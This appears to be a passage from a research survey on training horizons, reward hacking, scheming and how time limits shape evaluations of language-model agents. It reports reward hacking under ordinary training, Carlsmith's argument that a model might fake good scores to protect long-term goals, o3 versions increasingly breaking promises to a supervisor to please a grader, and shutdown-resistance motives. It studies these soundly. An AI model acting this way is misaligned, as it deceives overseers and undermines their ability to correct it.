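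In the original MONA experiments, the researchers calculated approval from a policy that already did the task as intended. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, replaced this ideal approval with approval from a trained model, which is closer to what a developer would have. Heath trained two simple classifiers on recorded behaviour, one to predict the intended outcome and one to predict the hack, and used the difference between their probabilities as the approval.

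| Training | Hacked (%) | Behaved as intended (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5 | 7.7 |
| MONA, ideal approval | 0.0 | 99.9 |
| MONA, best run with learned approval | 0.0 | 11.9 |

The figures in the first two rows come from result files that the MONA team released, so they don't independently confirm the result. The last row comes from a single short run of 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original. The agent mostly failed at the task, and it can't cheat without being able to push a box into a hole. Heath makes the same point and concludes that the open problem is to build learned approval informative enough to teach the task. It is unknown whether hacking would return with longer training.

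### What counts as an episode

MONA removes the reward for long plans, but the agent it trains may still make them, so a short scored period doesn't guarantee a short-sighted agent. Farquhar and colleagues point out that language models trained to predict one token at a time write coherent paragraphs. A model that acquired a character in earlier training might also pursue hacks that MONA never rewarded.

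Carlsmith defines the incentivized episode by cause and effect. It lasts as long as the consequences of a model's action can still change the updates that training makes to the model. If training runs from January to the end of June, the episode can't exceed six months and may be much shorter. Nothing that happens in July can affect an update in June.

What designers call an episode is often just a convenient unit, such as one game of chess or one conversation with a user. Carlsmith calls this the intuitive episode and warns against assuming that it matches the period over which training rewards planning. For example, someone might treat a language model's prediction of a single token as an episode. But the model reuses its internal calculations for later tokens, so training also favours calculations that help predict those.

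He suggests a simple test in which, every day, an agent can either take 1 for itself or give 10 to the next day's agent. The designers call each day an episode, but if training teaches the agent to give, the incentivized episode is longer than a day.

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, ran a test of this kind. Their agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous action and receives these rewards:

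| Previous action | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always earns 0.5 more on the current step but lowers the next step's reward by 1. An agent that always cooperates earns 0 per step, and one that always defects earns −0.5. The researchers set γ to 0, which should train agents to maximize only the current step's reward and therefore defect. Agents trained with REINFORCE, a standard algorithm that makes rewarded actions more likely, almost always defected.

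The researchers then added population-based training, in which many agents learn in parallel. At fixed intervals, an outer loop replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth, judged by their reward at the last step of the interval. With this addition, many agents learned to cooperate, especially in large populations with short intervals, even though the rewards and γ were unchanged. An agent that usually cooperates tends to start the scored step with the benefit of having cooperated just before, so the outer loop copies it.

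This happened even when the outer loop acted after every step and so had no period longer than one step to optimize. Krueger and colleagues attribute this to correlation: an agent inclined to cooperate now probably also cooperated a moment ago, and so has a higher reward now. To separate this effect from that of optimizing over a longer period, they tried an outer loop that maximized the sum of rewards over an interval. This loop produced cooperation only when the interval was longer than one step.

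Correlation can also mislead an agent without an outer loop. Q-learning, an algorithm that estimates the value of each action from the rewards that followed it, cooperated about 80 to 90% of the time in three of five runs, again with γ = 0. If both previous actions were equally common, defecting would earn 0 on average and cooperating would earn −0.5. But an agent that repeats itself mostly defects after defecting, which earns −0.5, and mostly cooperates after cooperating, which earns 0. Its value estimates for the two actions can therefore stay close together, and the agent keeps cooperating.

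These agents had no concept of the future. In the REINFORCE experiments, the whole policy was a single number, the tendency to defect. The cooperation came from selection, so the results show that a training process can reward later consequences even when its designers think it doesn't, but not that an agent will care about consequences the process never rewards.

Krueger and colleagues proposed context swapping as a remedy, which moves each agent to a different copy of the environment after every step. The next agent to arrive then gets the benefit of cooperation, so the cooperator gains no advantage in selection. Cooperation fell almost to the level seen without an outer loop, but it still reached up to 20% with ten agents and selection after every step.

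Swapping didn't work well in a more realistic simulation, where a program recommended news articles and the outer loop selected for accurate predictions of what users would click. The program could become more accurate by learning what users liked, or by changing their interests and driving away the less predictable ones. Across 20 runs, population-based training made the program more accurate but also changed the users faster. At equal accuracy, population-based training changed users more than ordinary training did only when accuracy was above 60%, so tests of weaker programs would not have revealed the problem.

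Developers also create outer loops by hand when they try several training methods and keep the one that works best. Carlsmith expects these loops to have much less influence than direct updates to a model, and leaves them out of his estimates.

### Goals that reach past the score

Carlsmith describes two ways a model could acquire a goal that extends beyond the incentivized episode, even if the designers have measured that episode correctly.

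One possibility is that a goal extending beyond the scored period arises for reasons unrelated to the score. For example, training might score a model on the gold coins it collects in ten minutes, but the model might come to want gold coins over all time. This goal might even score slightly higher than one limited to the ten minutes, if it is simpler and leaves the model more capacity for collecting coins. The model needn't know anything about its training for this to happen.

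The other begins with a model that already understands how its training works. A model with almost any long-term goal then has a reason to score well, since a good score may protect its goal from change or bring the model power later. Giving the model such a goal could therefore be an easy way for training to raise its score. This requires a series of small changes that each increase the reward, and *Scheming AIs* leaves open whether training can find such a series.

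Training gives the model no reason to care about later results, but it doesn't discourage the model from caring about them if long-sighted and short-sighted goals lead to the same actions during the episode. This is the case for the long-sighted and short-sighted managers when the check is at month 6.

The reply is stronger when short-term and long-term goals conflict. With a check at month 3, a manager who openly serves the business's long-term interest scores worse than a short-sighted one, so repeated training on such cases would weed out the long-sighted manager. Developers could create such cases by offering the model chances to give up reward now for a larger benefit after the episode. *Scheming AIs* lists this penalty as one reason to be less worried.

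But it works only while the model doesn't understand the test. A long-sighted manager who realizes that a poor score means dismissal may choose Harvest to stay and pursue the long-term goal later. The score then no longer distinguishes the two managers. The long-sighted one has to work out each time that pretending is worthwhile, and the extra reasoning may lower its performance. Carlsmith guesses that this disadvantage outweighs the advantage of being able to have a simpler goal. The sceptic is therefore right that the score alone is no reason to expect long-term goals, but would be wrong to conclude that a short episode rules them out.

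In 2023, Carlsmith gave a personal estimate of about 25% for the probability of such scheming if standard training on varied, long real-world tasks produced a model that was somewhat better than humans, had coherent goals and understood its situation. He also suggested shorter training tasks as a fairly simple way to reduce the risk.

Carlsmith thinks that episode length affects how likely a model is to develop goals that outlast the scored period. Training on year-long projects directly rewards a model for pursuing outcomes across the whole year. It also gives even a model whose only goal is its score a long time to deceive people or gain control of the process. This is a drawback of the realistic, months-long training that an agent would need to learn the late consequences of its work.

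Training on short episodes can also produce long-term goals if the developers giving feedback think ahead. Carlsmith imagines developers who immediately reward a model for actions that seem likely to increase a company's long-term profit. The model might learn to pursue the reward or, if the developers judge well enough, long-term profit itself. He doesn't count forecasts as extending the incentivized episode, because the updates depend on a prediction, not the later result. But he notes that a perfect forecast would produce the same updates as waiting for the outcome.

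MONA's approval is a forecast of this kind. MONA keeps the incentivized episode to one step, but the approval rewards behaviour that is meant to serve the distant future. A model trained this way could learn the goal of getting approval for its current action, or the goal of bringing about the future the overseer has in mind. MONA limits which plans earn a reward but doesn't determine which of these goals the model learns.

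### Aiming at the grader

Recent evidence concerns models that aim at the score itself. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, examined versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that included no safety training. Reward-seeking was difficult to detect because a model trying to please its grader acts like one trying to do what its developers want whenever the grader and developers agree.

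The researchers therefore gave models false beliefs in which the two conflicted. They trained one copy on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos, according to which the grader rewards completing the task and OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. They trained another copy on documents that reversed the two preferences. They used documents rather than simply stating the preferences in the instructions because a capable model might recognise such instructions as a test. Each copy then faced a task that it could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor.

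| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards task completion (%) | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40 | 24 |
| Late in training | 87 | 9 |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. On 14 coding evaluations, the researchers also instilled beliefs about harmless style choices, such as single or double quotation marks. Later versions again tended to side more with the grader, while their responses to conflicts that didn't involve the grader changed much less. The trend was stronger on some tasks than others, and these results apply to o3 before safety training, not to the product OpenAI released.

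If such a model's only goal is a good grade, it plans as far ahead as it predicts the grader will look, so it has no fixed planning horizon of its own. Like the deferring manager, it would change its plan if it learned that the time of the check had changed. Making it better at predicting later consequences wouldn't help an owner who checks too early.

But it might also want the grade as a means to something later. Højmark and colleagues define reward-seeking to include both a model that values approval as an end and one that uses approval to avoid modification or gain influence. Both behave the same way when a grader is present, so the increase during training isn't evidence for or against o3 having acquired goals that extend beyond the episode. It does support one premise of Carlsmith's argument, that training can produce models whose behaviour depends on what they believe earns reward.

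Researchers could use the same method to test the horizon more directly. They could teach one copy of the model that the grader examines a project when the model submits it, and another that the grader examines it again six months later. If only the second copy avoided shortcuts that cause trouble later, its concern for later results would depend on the grader. To detect a goal that extends past the last grading, researchers would also need to give the model choices whose consequences come after the last date it expects anyone to check.

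### No preference about how long a run lasts

Long-term goals can give an agent a reason to resist being switched off. The philosopher Elliott Thornley has proposed removing that reason without making the agent short-sighted. As *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) describes the proposal, the agent should prefer one possible run to another only if both are the same length. It would prefer a good six-month run to a bad one, but have no preference between a six-month run and a three-month one.

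Carissa Cullen and colleagues (2026) trained agents towards this in small grid worlds. Their reward function, DReST, gives less reward for repeating runs of the same length, so an agent does best by varying how long its runs last. They measured neutrality, which is highest when the agent produces each available run length equally often, and usefulness, which is how well it performs given the length. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* reports that the agents came close to the maximum on both.

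The usefulness measure can hide a lower average result. If the business manager could close at either month 3 or month 6 and were perfectly neutral between them, it would choose each half the time. The best plans for those dates end with 15 and 24, so it would average 19.5, while always staying open until month 6 would bring 24. The manager would still count as fully useful, because each plan is the best one for its length.

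Neutrality also doesn't change how the agent acts as a run ends. In the runs that close at month 3, the manager still chooses Harvest. The proposal removes a reason to postpone the end, but the owner still needs to set a terminal value if the condition of the business matters afterwards. Results from grid worlds with a few possible lengths provide little evidence about a language model that could affect its own shutdown in ways its designers haven't listed.

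## Time limits and rankings in tests of language-model agents

A test with a single time limit can't separate the effect of cutting runs short from the effect of telling the agent its deadline. Cole and colleagues could separate the two in OWE-Bench because they ran the same tasks under different limits.

The benchmark has 26 engineering tasks, such as designing an electric aircraft, speeding up a database and forecasting storm surges, with time limits of 4 to 18 hours. The agent develops its solution on example cases, and a separate program grades the result on hidden ones. A score of 0 means the result is as good as the starting solution, and 100 is the estimated best achievable result. No task has a pass mark, so the agent has to decide when to stop.

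### The same task with a longer limit

In the simplest experiment, the researchers kept the task and tools the same and changed only the limit. They did this with Claude Opus 5.5 and with Z.ai's GLM-5.3.

| Model and task | Limit (hours) | Average hours worked | Change in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5, aircraft design | 4 → 8 | 1.2 → 2.5 | +14.3 |
| Opus 5.5, aircraft design | 8 → 16 | 2.5 → 8.9 | +10.8 |
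| Opus 5.5, storm-surge forecasting | 4 → 8 | 2.3 → 3.4 | +7.1 |
| GLM-5.3, aircraft design | 8 → 16 | 1.6 → 1.6 | about 0 |

The 95% confidence interval for the first gain is 8.2 to 20.7 points. No Opus run reached its limit, and 38 of the 48 eight-hour aircraft runs ended within four hours. The longer limit therefore seems to have helped mostly by changing how Opus worked, although the other ten runs continued past hour four.

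The aircraft task allows twelve test flights in a simulator. Under both the four-hour and the eight-hour limit, Opus used all twelve and usually submitted its design 15 to 20 minutes after the last one. It typically made the last flight after 51 minutes under the four-hour limit and after 79 minutes under the eight-hour limit. With sixteen hours, it spaced the flights about four times as far apart and typically kept working for another 2.6 hours after the last one. Opus could have kept its eight-hour pace under the four-hour limit and still finished with time to spare, so the shorter limit didn't require it to work faster.

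GLM-5.3 made its flights at the same pace under both limits. Across all 26 tasks, however, it worked longer when the limit was longer, so this result doesn't show that deadlines have no effect on it in general. Its aircraft scored below the starting design on average, and it may have been unable to make use of more time on this task.

These comparisons are true experiments because each used the same model, task and harness (the software that gives a model its tools and runs it as an agent). The sixteen-hour result for Opus is slightly weaker evidence than the others because the researchers collected it three days after the eight-hour runs.

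### Which model leads at which limit

Cole and colleagues also ran six models on every task with time limits from 1/128 to 1/2 of the normal limit, and compared the results with those at the full limit. For an eight-hour task, the shortest limit is less than four minutes. The table shows the average scores of the four strongest models at some of these limits.

| Share of the full limit | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.2 | GPT-6.1 Sol | Claude Opus 5.5 |
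|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/128 | 8.1 | 2.9 | 6.7 | 2.3 |
| 1/32 | 14.7 | 9.0 | 14.7 | 4.9 |
| 1/8 | 27.6 | 22.1 | 26.6 | 14.4 |
| 1/4 | 32.3 | 34.1 | 32.1 | 21.4 |
| 1/2 | 38.6 | 43.5 | 37.2 | 31.6 |
| Full | 44.2 | 54.6 | 41.2 | 41.6 |

Astra leads Fable by 5 to 7 points at every time limit up to 1/8 of the full limit. The two are about level at 1/4, and Fable leads by 10 points at the full limit. Opus is 12 points behind Sol at 1/8 and level with it at the full limit. A company that used one-hour tests to choose a model for full working days could easily pick the wrong one.

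The models also differ in how much of the limit they use. Astra and Sol work almost to the end of every limit, and often start jobs in the background so they can keep working while they wait for results. Fable stops after 82 to 88% of the time and Opus after 60 to 75%, whether the limit is a few minutes or many hours. All the models ran in the same harness, so differences in tools don't explain the ranking, but every score depends partly on when the model stops. At 1/8 of the limit, Fable leaves 15% of its time unused. Judging by how fast its score rises with longer limits, using that time might add two or three points, about half of Astra's lead.

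The ranking also depends on what the evaluator limits. With the same number of tokens, Astra scores highest at every amount its runs reach, and Fable overtakes it only by using more tokens than Astra ever does. At the same cost, Sol scores highest from about $0.33 to $50 per attempt. In *AutoDataBench* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026), agents write new training tasks for another model, by default within 45 minutes. The strongest agent scored substantially higher when given four times as long, but the cost of each usable task barely changed. The agent's low score at 45 minutes therefore partly reflects how slowly it works.

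Wijk and colleagues (2024) found a similar pattern when they compared agents with human experts on the seven research-engineering problems in RE-Bench, an earlier benchmark. According to the summary in *Benchmarking the Residual* (Peng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026), agents lead when the total time is short, but people gain more from additional time. Cole and colleagues note that, given the same total time, some agents did best with many 30-minute attempts and others with fewer two-hour attempts.

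### One long run or several short ones

Cole and colleagues tested Opus and Sol on five tasks, giving each model either one run with the full time limit or two separate runs with half the limit each. With two runs, the model submitted whichever result did better on the example cases. The researchers repeated each version 48 times for every model and task.

The single long run scored 5.7 points higher on average than choosing between two half-length runs. One half-length run scored 9.7 points less than a full-length run, and choosing between two recovered 4.0 of those points. Even if the agents had known the hidden scores when they chose, two short runs would have ended 3.4 points behind. The long run's advantage was largest, at 13 points, in training a small language model to handle longer texts. It was 7 to 8 points on the aircraft task and on designing concrete buildings. The two approaches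 tied on the other two tasks.

More time doesn't always help. On two of the tasks, the score rose by about 9 points in the second quarter of a full-length run but only 2 in the last quarter. When the researchers gave the finished work to a new run of the same model for another hour, the average gain was half a point, too small to distinguish from zero. On one task, the extra hour lowered Opus's score by about 5 points, while its score on the example cases stayed the same. Across both models, 92 of these extra runs made the work worse. In 80 of those, the score on the example cases held steady or rose, so the agents had little sign that they were doing damage.

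Hu, Xiao and colleagues (2026) found more mixed results in *Infrathon*. Their 25 tasks involve speeding up or improving the software that trains and runs AI models, with 12 or 24 hours for each. On six tasks, they compared one long run with two half-length or four quarter-length runs that used the same total computing time. The best of four short runs averaged 102.6% of the long run's score on tasks that involved a single computation, 96.9% on components that combine several computations, and 77.3% on whole systems.

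The better choice also depended on the model. Opus 5.5 did better with short runs on three of the six tasks, whereas Astra did better with one long run on all six. Each comparison has only one long run, so luck may have decided some of the results. Infrathon counts a run's best valid score on the hidden tests, while OWE-Bench grades the last submission. Infrathon's rule helps short runs because nobody has to guess which result is best, and it helps long runs because later mistakes can't lower the score.

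### Early scores taken from long runs

Hu and colleagues ran six models once on each of their 25 tasks. They could then calculate the ranking at any point during the runs. Because the tasks use different units, they ranked the models on each task and converted each model's average rank to a scale from 0 to 100, where 100 means first place on every task.

| Share of the time used | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
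|---|---|---|
| 25% | 79.2 | 84.0 |
| 50% | 89.6 | 80.0 |
| 100% | 91.2 | 75.2 |

Astra led after a quarter of the time, and Opus led after half. The overall ranking of the six models didn't change after the halfway point, although three tasks had a different leader then than at the end.

The best score improved in the second half in 135 of the 150 runs. That count includes improvements of any size, so it isn't strong evidence for long tests by itself. The median gain was about 3%, though 33 runs improved by over 10%. In 51 runs, the agent beat its best score after going at least a quarter of the total time without improving it. On one task, the best score of the model Qwen 3.8 Flash stayed at 6.05 for almost seven hours and then rose to 8.58.

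These early rankings measure something slightly different from the ones in OWE-Bench. In OWE-Bench, an agent scored at 1/4 of the limit knew it had only that much time, while in Infrathon, an agent scored at 25% was planning for the full period. Similarly, if an owner tells a manager that the check is in month 6 but looks at the books in month 3, Invest will be at −6. If the manager had expected a check in month 3, they could have chosen a different plan. An early score from a long run can therefore underrate an agent that puts preparation first.

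One comparison in OWE-Bench suggests that this difference may be small. On two tasks, half-length runs finished with about the same scores as full-length runs had at their halfway point. Cole and colleagues chose this comparison after seeing the data, and it covers only two models, Opus and Sol, and tasks on which an agent can improve its solution bit by bit. The difference could be much larger on a task that requires months of building before anything works.

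The Infrathon ranking is hard to attribute to the models alone because Opus ran in Claude Code, Anthropic's own harness, while the other five models ran in OpenAI's Codex CLI. A harness can affect how an agent searches files, runs tests and recovers from errors, so Opus's lead may be partly due to Claude Code. An agent's choice to stop matters less in Infrathon than in OWE-Bench, because the Infrathon software told agents to continue whenever they tried to finish early.

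### Time allowed and time worked

Most benchmarks let agents stop at any time, so a score at the deadline depends on both how long the agent kept working and how fast it improved. *Long-Horizon Scaling* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) separates these two factors using records from two benchmarks. AutoLab has 36 research-engineering tasks with limits of 2 to 12 hours, and FrontierSWE has software tasks with a 20-hour limit. The data cover 665 AutoLab runs by seven models in one shared harness and 1,517 public FrontierSWE runs by nine models.

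On AutoLab, the agent decided to stop in 66% of the runs, typically after about a third of the time. On FrontierSWE, 77% of the runs ended before the deadline. Once a run ends, its best score can't rise any more, so at any moment:

average progress of all runs = share of runs still working × average progress of those runs

Across all runs on AutoLab, agents gained points almost nine times more slowly late in the allotted time than early on. Over the same period, the share of runs in which the agent was still working fell from 81% to 44%. On a logarithmic scale, the agents that had stopped account for 28% of the slowdown, and slower gains in the runs that continued account for the rest.

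The next table shows the points each model gained after the first 5% of the time limit, divided by the time allowed and, separately, by the time the agent worked. The unit of time is the full time limit, and ranks are in brackets.

| Model | Median share of time used | Gain per time allowed | Gain per time worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 95% | 51.9 (1) | 64.7 (5) |
| GLM-5.2 | 100% | 51.2 (2) | 59.9 (6) |
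| Kimi K2.7 | 68% | 49.1 (3) | 71.5 (4) |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 64% | 46.4 (4) | 78.6 (3) |
| LongCat-2.0 | 99% | 43.5 (5) | 59.6 (7) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 21% | 41.6 (6) | 122.8 (1) |
| GPT-5.5 | 21% | 32.3 (7) | 118.6 (2) |

Gemini and GPT-5.5 rank last by time allowed but first by time worked. Ranking by time worked is also biased, because early progress is usually the easiest and agents that stop early therefore get higher rates. An agent that gains 30 points in its first hour and 10 in its second averages 20 points an hour. If it had stopped after the first hour, it would have averaged 30, with a worse result. To reduce this bias, Zheng and colleagues also compared all the models over the same early period, from 5% to 20% of the limit. Gemini still ranked first and GPT-5.5 third, so their high rates don't come only from stopping before progress gets harder.

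These records can't show what would have happened if the agents had continued. The closest evidence comes from runs in which the same model had a similar score on the same task at that moment but kept going. By the deadline, those runs had gained 4.8 points on AutoLab and 7.2 on FrontierSWE. But the agents in them may have continued because they had better ideas left. Hu and colleagues describe three runs in which their software made an agent continue after it had declared the work complete, and the scores rose by 7%, 14% and 25%. They selected these cases, so the typical gain may be smaller. A proper experiment would choose at random which agents are allowed to stop.

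The AutoLab agents tended to stop right after submitting something for grading, even if it hadn't improved their score, and usually not because time was short. When an agent chose to stop, its final message described the work as complete 87% of the time. Agents checked the clock in only 10% of runs. In OWE-Bench, by contrast, Opus 5.5 usually read its deadline in its first or second step. The two benchmarks used different models and harnesses, and either could explain the difference.

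### When a stalled run is worth continuing

Because both sets of records include intermediate scores, Zheng and colleagues could calculate how other stopping rules would have performed. Under one rule, whenever an agent stopped early, a new run of the same model used the remaining time, and the better result counted. This added 4.4 points on AutoLab and 3.5 on FrontierSWE. When the rule also restarted agents that had gone a fifth of the time without improvement, the results fell by 4.6 and 11.5 points, because restarting discarded work the agents could have built on.

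The researchers found that the longer a run had gone without a new best score, the less likely it was to reach one in the next step, but the improvement was no smaller when it came. The size of the improvement depended instead on how much room the run had left to improve. When a run was 10 points behind other runs by the same model on the same task, its next improvement was 6.5 points larger on AutoLab and 8.7 points larger on FrontierSWE. A rule that ends every stalled run therefore ends some of the runs that could improve the most.

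One stopping rule compares a run's current score with other models' results on the same task and ends the run when the expected gain no longer justifies the time. With an average of half the time limit per task, it scored 5.9 points higher on AutoLab and 5.4 points higher on FrontierSWE than the best simpler rules. The rule requires earlier results on the task, which an evaluator who tests many models has but someone with a new problem usually doesn't.

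Every restart rule assumes that an agent works the same way when it has less time left. Zheng and colleagues defend this assumption by noting that the agents rarely checked the clock. In the OWE-Bench experiments, however, Opus 5.5 adjusted its pace to the time limit, so the assumption would fail for that model. The gains from restarting are therefore estimates that researchers still have to test in live runs.

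### Partial credit at the end

Long tasks create another scoring problem, because an agent that does nearly everything right can still fail. *OSWORLD 2.0* (XLANG Lab and collaborators, 2026) has 108 tasks on a simulated office computer, such as filing an expense claim with evidence from emails and bank records. The median task takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours. The benchmark checks the final state of the computer against an average of 27 conditions per task and gives partial credit for each one met.

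They call these conditions checkpoints, but the grader reads all of them at the end and in no fixed order, so the result is a more detailed endpoint score. If an agent attaches the right receipt early and deletes it later, it gets no credit for it. To find out when the agent made progress or undid it, an evaluator has to score saved versions of the work, as in the AutoLab and Infrathon records.

Partial credit can change the ranking even at a single moment:

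| Model | Partial credit (%) | Tasks fully completed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 54.8 | 20.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 49.5 | 13.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 48.9 | 18.2 |

GPT-5.5 scores slightly higher than Opus 4.7 on partial credit but completes fewer tasks. Which measure is better depends on how useful the unfinished work is. Half a set of edited photographs may be useful, but an expense claim that the agent prepared and never submitted pays nothing.

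GPT-5.5 completed about 14% of the tasks whether it could take 150, 300 or 500 steps. With 500 steps available, it used only 95 on average, so most of its runs probably ended before even the smallest limit could affect them. Raising the limit didn't help this agent, but the result doesn't show whether more work would have helped.

### Comparing stages with the whole run

In *OSWORLD 2.0*, the share of completed tasks falls as the tasks get longer, and none of the models in this comparison completed any that take a person more than 163 minutes. Longer tasks offer more chances to make an ordinary mistake, so this decline does not necessarily mean that agents lose track of their plans over long periods. If a task has 27 conditions and an agent meets each one 95% of the time, with independent errors, it completes only 25% of such tasks.

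Peng and colleagues propose a way to take this into account. The evaluator divides the task into stages and starts the agent separately at each one, with all the earlier stages already done correctly. If q₁ is its success rate on the first stage, q₂ on the second and so on, the expected success rate for the whole task is:

P_expected = q₁ × q₂ × … × q_n

The evaluator then has the same agent do the whole task unaided and compares its success rate with P_expected, the rate predicted from its success on the separate steps. Peng and colleagues define the horizon residual as the natural logarithm of P_expected divided by the observed success rate. For example, an agent that makes each of four repairs correctly 80% of the time should complete all four in 0.8⁴, or about 41%, of its attempts. If it succeeds in only 10%, the residual is about 1.41, which means the whole run is harder than its success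 on the separate repairs would predict.

The size of this gap doesn't show its cause. The agent may get confused by its growing record of earlier steps, forget the original goal or fail to recover from a mistake. To test one of these explanations, the evaluator has to change one thing at a time, for example by clearing the agent's record between stages while leaving its work in place. Peng and colleagues mention a benchmark of long software projects in which agents shortened their record partway through 71 runs. None of those runs succeeded, compared with 8.9% of the others. Shortening the record may have caused the failures, or runs that were already in trouble may have been more likely to need it.

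The prediction also depends on how the evaluator sets up the stages. Telling the agent what each stage requires gives it information it would have to work out itself in a full run. The separate stages may also get more total time than the full run. Even when the total is the same, as with four one-hour stages and one four-hour run, an agent that adjusts its pace to the stated limit, like Opus 5.5, may work differently in each. Peng and colleagues therefore recommend testing both with equal time per stage and with equal total time. They also recommend drawing a conclusion only if the residual has the same sign under several reasonable ways of dividing the task. None of the studies they reviewed had carried out the whole procedure.

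Comparing the success rates at each stage can show where the gap appears. In the example with four repairs, the contributions to the residual might be 0.2, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.1, so the largest loss would be at the third repair. But the cause may lie earlier, for example if the first repair passed its own test with a shortcut that made the third one much harder. An evaluator could check this by replacing the agent's first repair with a sound one and rerunning the rest.

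## What agents do at the last check and what appears after it

Researchers can use repeated games to see how an agent responds to an approaching end. They have the agent make the same choice many times and tell it which round is the last.

### The last round of a repeated game

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players simultaneously choose whether to cooperate or defect. In the standard version, each earns 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 5 and the other player earns nothing. If they play repeatedly and both know that round 10 is the last, backward induction leads them to defect in every round. Nobody can punish a defection in round 10, which removes the reason to cooperate in round 9, and so on back to round 1.

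Many partners don't reason this way. A simple program called tit-for-tat cooperates in round 1 and then copies the other player's previous move. Over ten rounds against tit-for-tat, an agent earns:

- 5 + 9 × 1 = 14 if it always defects
- 10 × 3 = 30 if it always cooperates
- 9 × 3 + 5 = 32 if it cooperates nine times and then defects

A myopic agent takes the 5 in round 1 and ends with 14. The highest-scoring plan looks the same as steady cooperation until the last round.

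*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 language models on ten cooperation games, including four versions of the prisoner's dilemma. The instructions stated the total number of rounds and the current round. The data include 7,668 ten-round sequences. The table shows how often some of the models cooperated.

| Model | Round 1 (%) | Round 5 (%) | Round 9 (%) | Round 10 (%) |
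|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100 | 79.2 | 55.6 | 56.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100 | 75.6 | 58.9 | 58.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100 | 73.6 | 60.9 | 32.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86.9 | 65.6 | 54.1 | 0.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 89.7 | 57.4 | 47.1 | 1.5 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.4 | 1.9 | 1.3 | 0.5 |

Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in more than half of the ninth rounds and in none of the tenth. GPT-4.1 did almost the same. Cooperation did not drop at the end for Opus 4.6 or Sonnet 4.6, but it fell by nearly half for Sonnet 4.5. People typically cooperate in 10 to 20% of final rounds.

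Gemini 3 Pro cooperated while cooperation could still bring later rewards and stopped when it couldn't. A myopic agent would have defected from the start, as GPT-5 Nano nearly always did. Affonso also found that the Gemini 3 models often wrote about trust and reputation up to round 9, then switched to words such as "strategic" and "defect" in round 10.

Affonso suggests that the Claude models value cooperation for its own sake, but adds that they may not apply backward induction to these choices. Opus 4.6's 57% cooperation rate in the final round also depends on its opponents. It cooperated 93% of the time after an opponent had cooperated and less than 5% of the time after a defection. At those rates, it would cooperate in 57% of final rounds if about 59% of its opponents had cooperated in round 9. Opus 4.6 may therefore have treated round 10 like any other round, copying its opponent's previous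 move.

The rates also combine ten different games. In one, players decide whether to visit a bar that may be too crowded. The best choice depends on what the others do, so some "cooperation" in the last round may be self-interested. The strongest models played only against fixed programs, and played each game only once against each program, so small differences between these models mean little. But a fall from 54% to zero is much too large to be due to chance.

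### When the end is uncertain

An evaluator can also tell the agent the probability p that the game will end after each round. The game then lasts 1/p rounds on average, so against a partner who never forgives a defection, an agent that always cooperates can expect 3/p points. An agent that always defects can expect 5 points in the first round and 1 in each later round, for a total of 5 + (1 − p)/p. The two totals are equal at p = 50%, so always cooperating scores higher if the game is more likely to continue than to end.

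In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) ran tournaments with three values of p and told the models what p was. The next table compares the expected points against an unforgiving partner with how often two models cooperated across all their matches. The expected points ignore the study's limit of 30 rounds.

| Chance of ending after each round | Points for cooperating | Points for defecting | Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated (%) | GPT-4o mini cooperated (%) |
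|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30 | 14 | 85 | 88 |
| 25% | 12 | 8 | 77 | 87 |
| 75% | 4 | 5.3 | 2 | 96 |

Gemini 2.5 Flash almost stopped cooperating where cooperation was no longer advantageous, while GPT-4o mini cooperated more than before. After each phase of the tournament, the researchers made more copies of the strategies with the best scores. In the 75% condition, Gemini grew from 2 of the 24 players to 16, and GPT-4o mini disappeared.

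GPT-4o mini may have cooperated more at a 75% chance of ending because the matches were so short. About three quarters of all moves were opening moves, so a model that tends to open with cooperation had few chances to retaliate. The researchers also ran each condition only once, and the mix of opponents changed along the way. Both models were small, and developers have since released much stronger ones.

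A model can respond to the kind of ending it is told about without responding to how close the end is. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) tested this with versions of Qwen 2.5 ranging from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. Four players each received 20 tokens per round and chose how many to put into a common pot. Every token in the pot paid 0.4 tokens to each player, so each token contributed cost its giver a net 0.6 and paid the group 1.6 in total.

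The instruction-tuned version of the largest model contributed 1.8 to 3.3 tokens more per round when the game had no fixed end than when it had a known one. But it didn't contribute less as the known end came closer. Even when the instructions pointed out the final round, it contributed its usual amount in all but one of the settings that control how random its answers are. The smaller models contributed about the same with and without a fixed end. In the human data Teo used for comparison, contributions fell by 0.91 tokens per round.

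Teo concludes that the model recalls a level of cooperation that fits the type of game rather than working backwards from the end. Recall could also partly explain the behavior of the models that do defect in round 10. Game theory textbooks recommend defecting in the last round, so a model might have learned that rule without being able to plan backwards in an unfamiliar situation.

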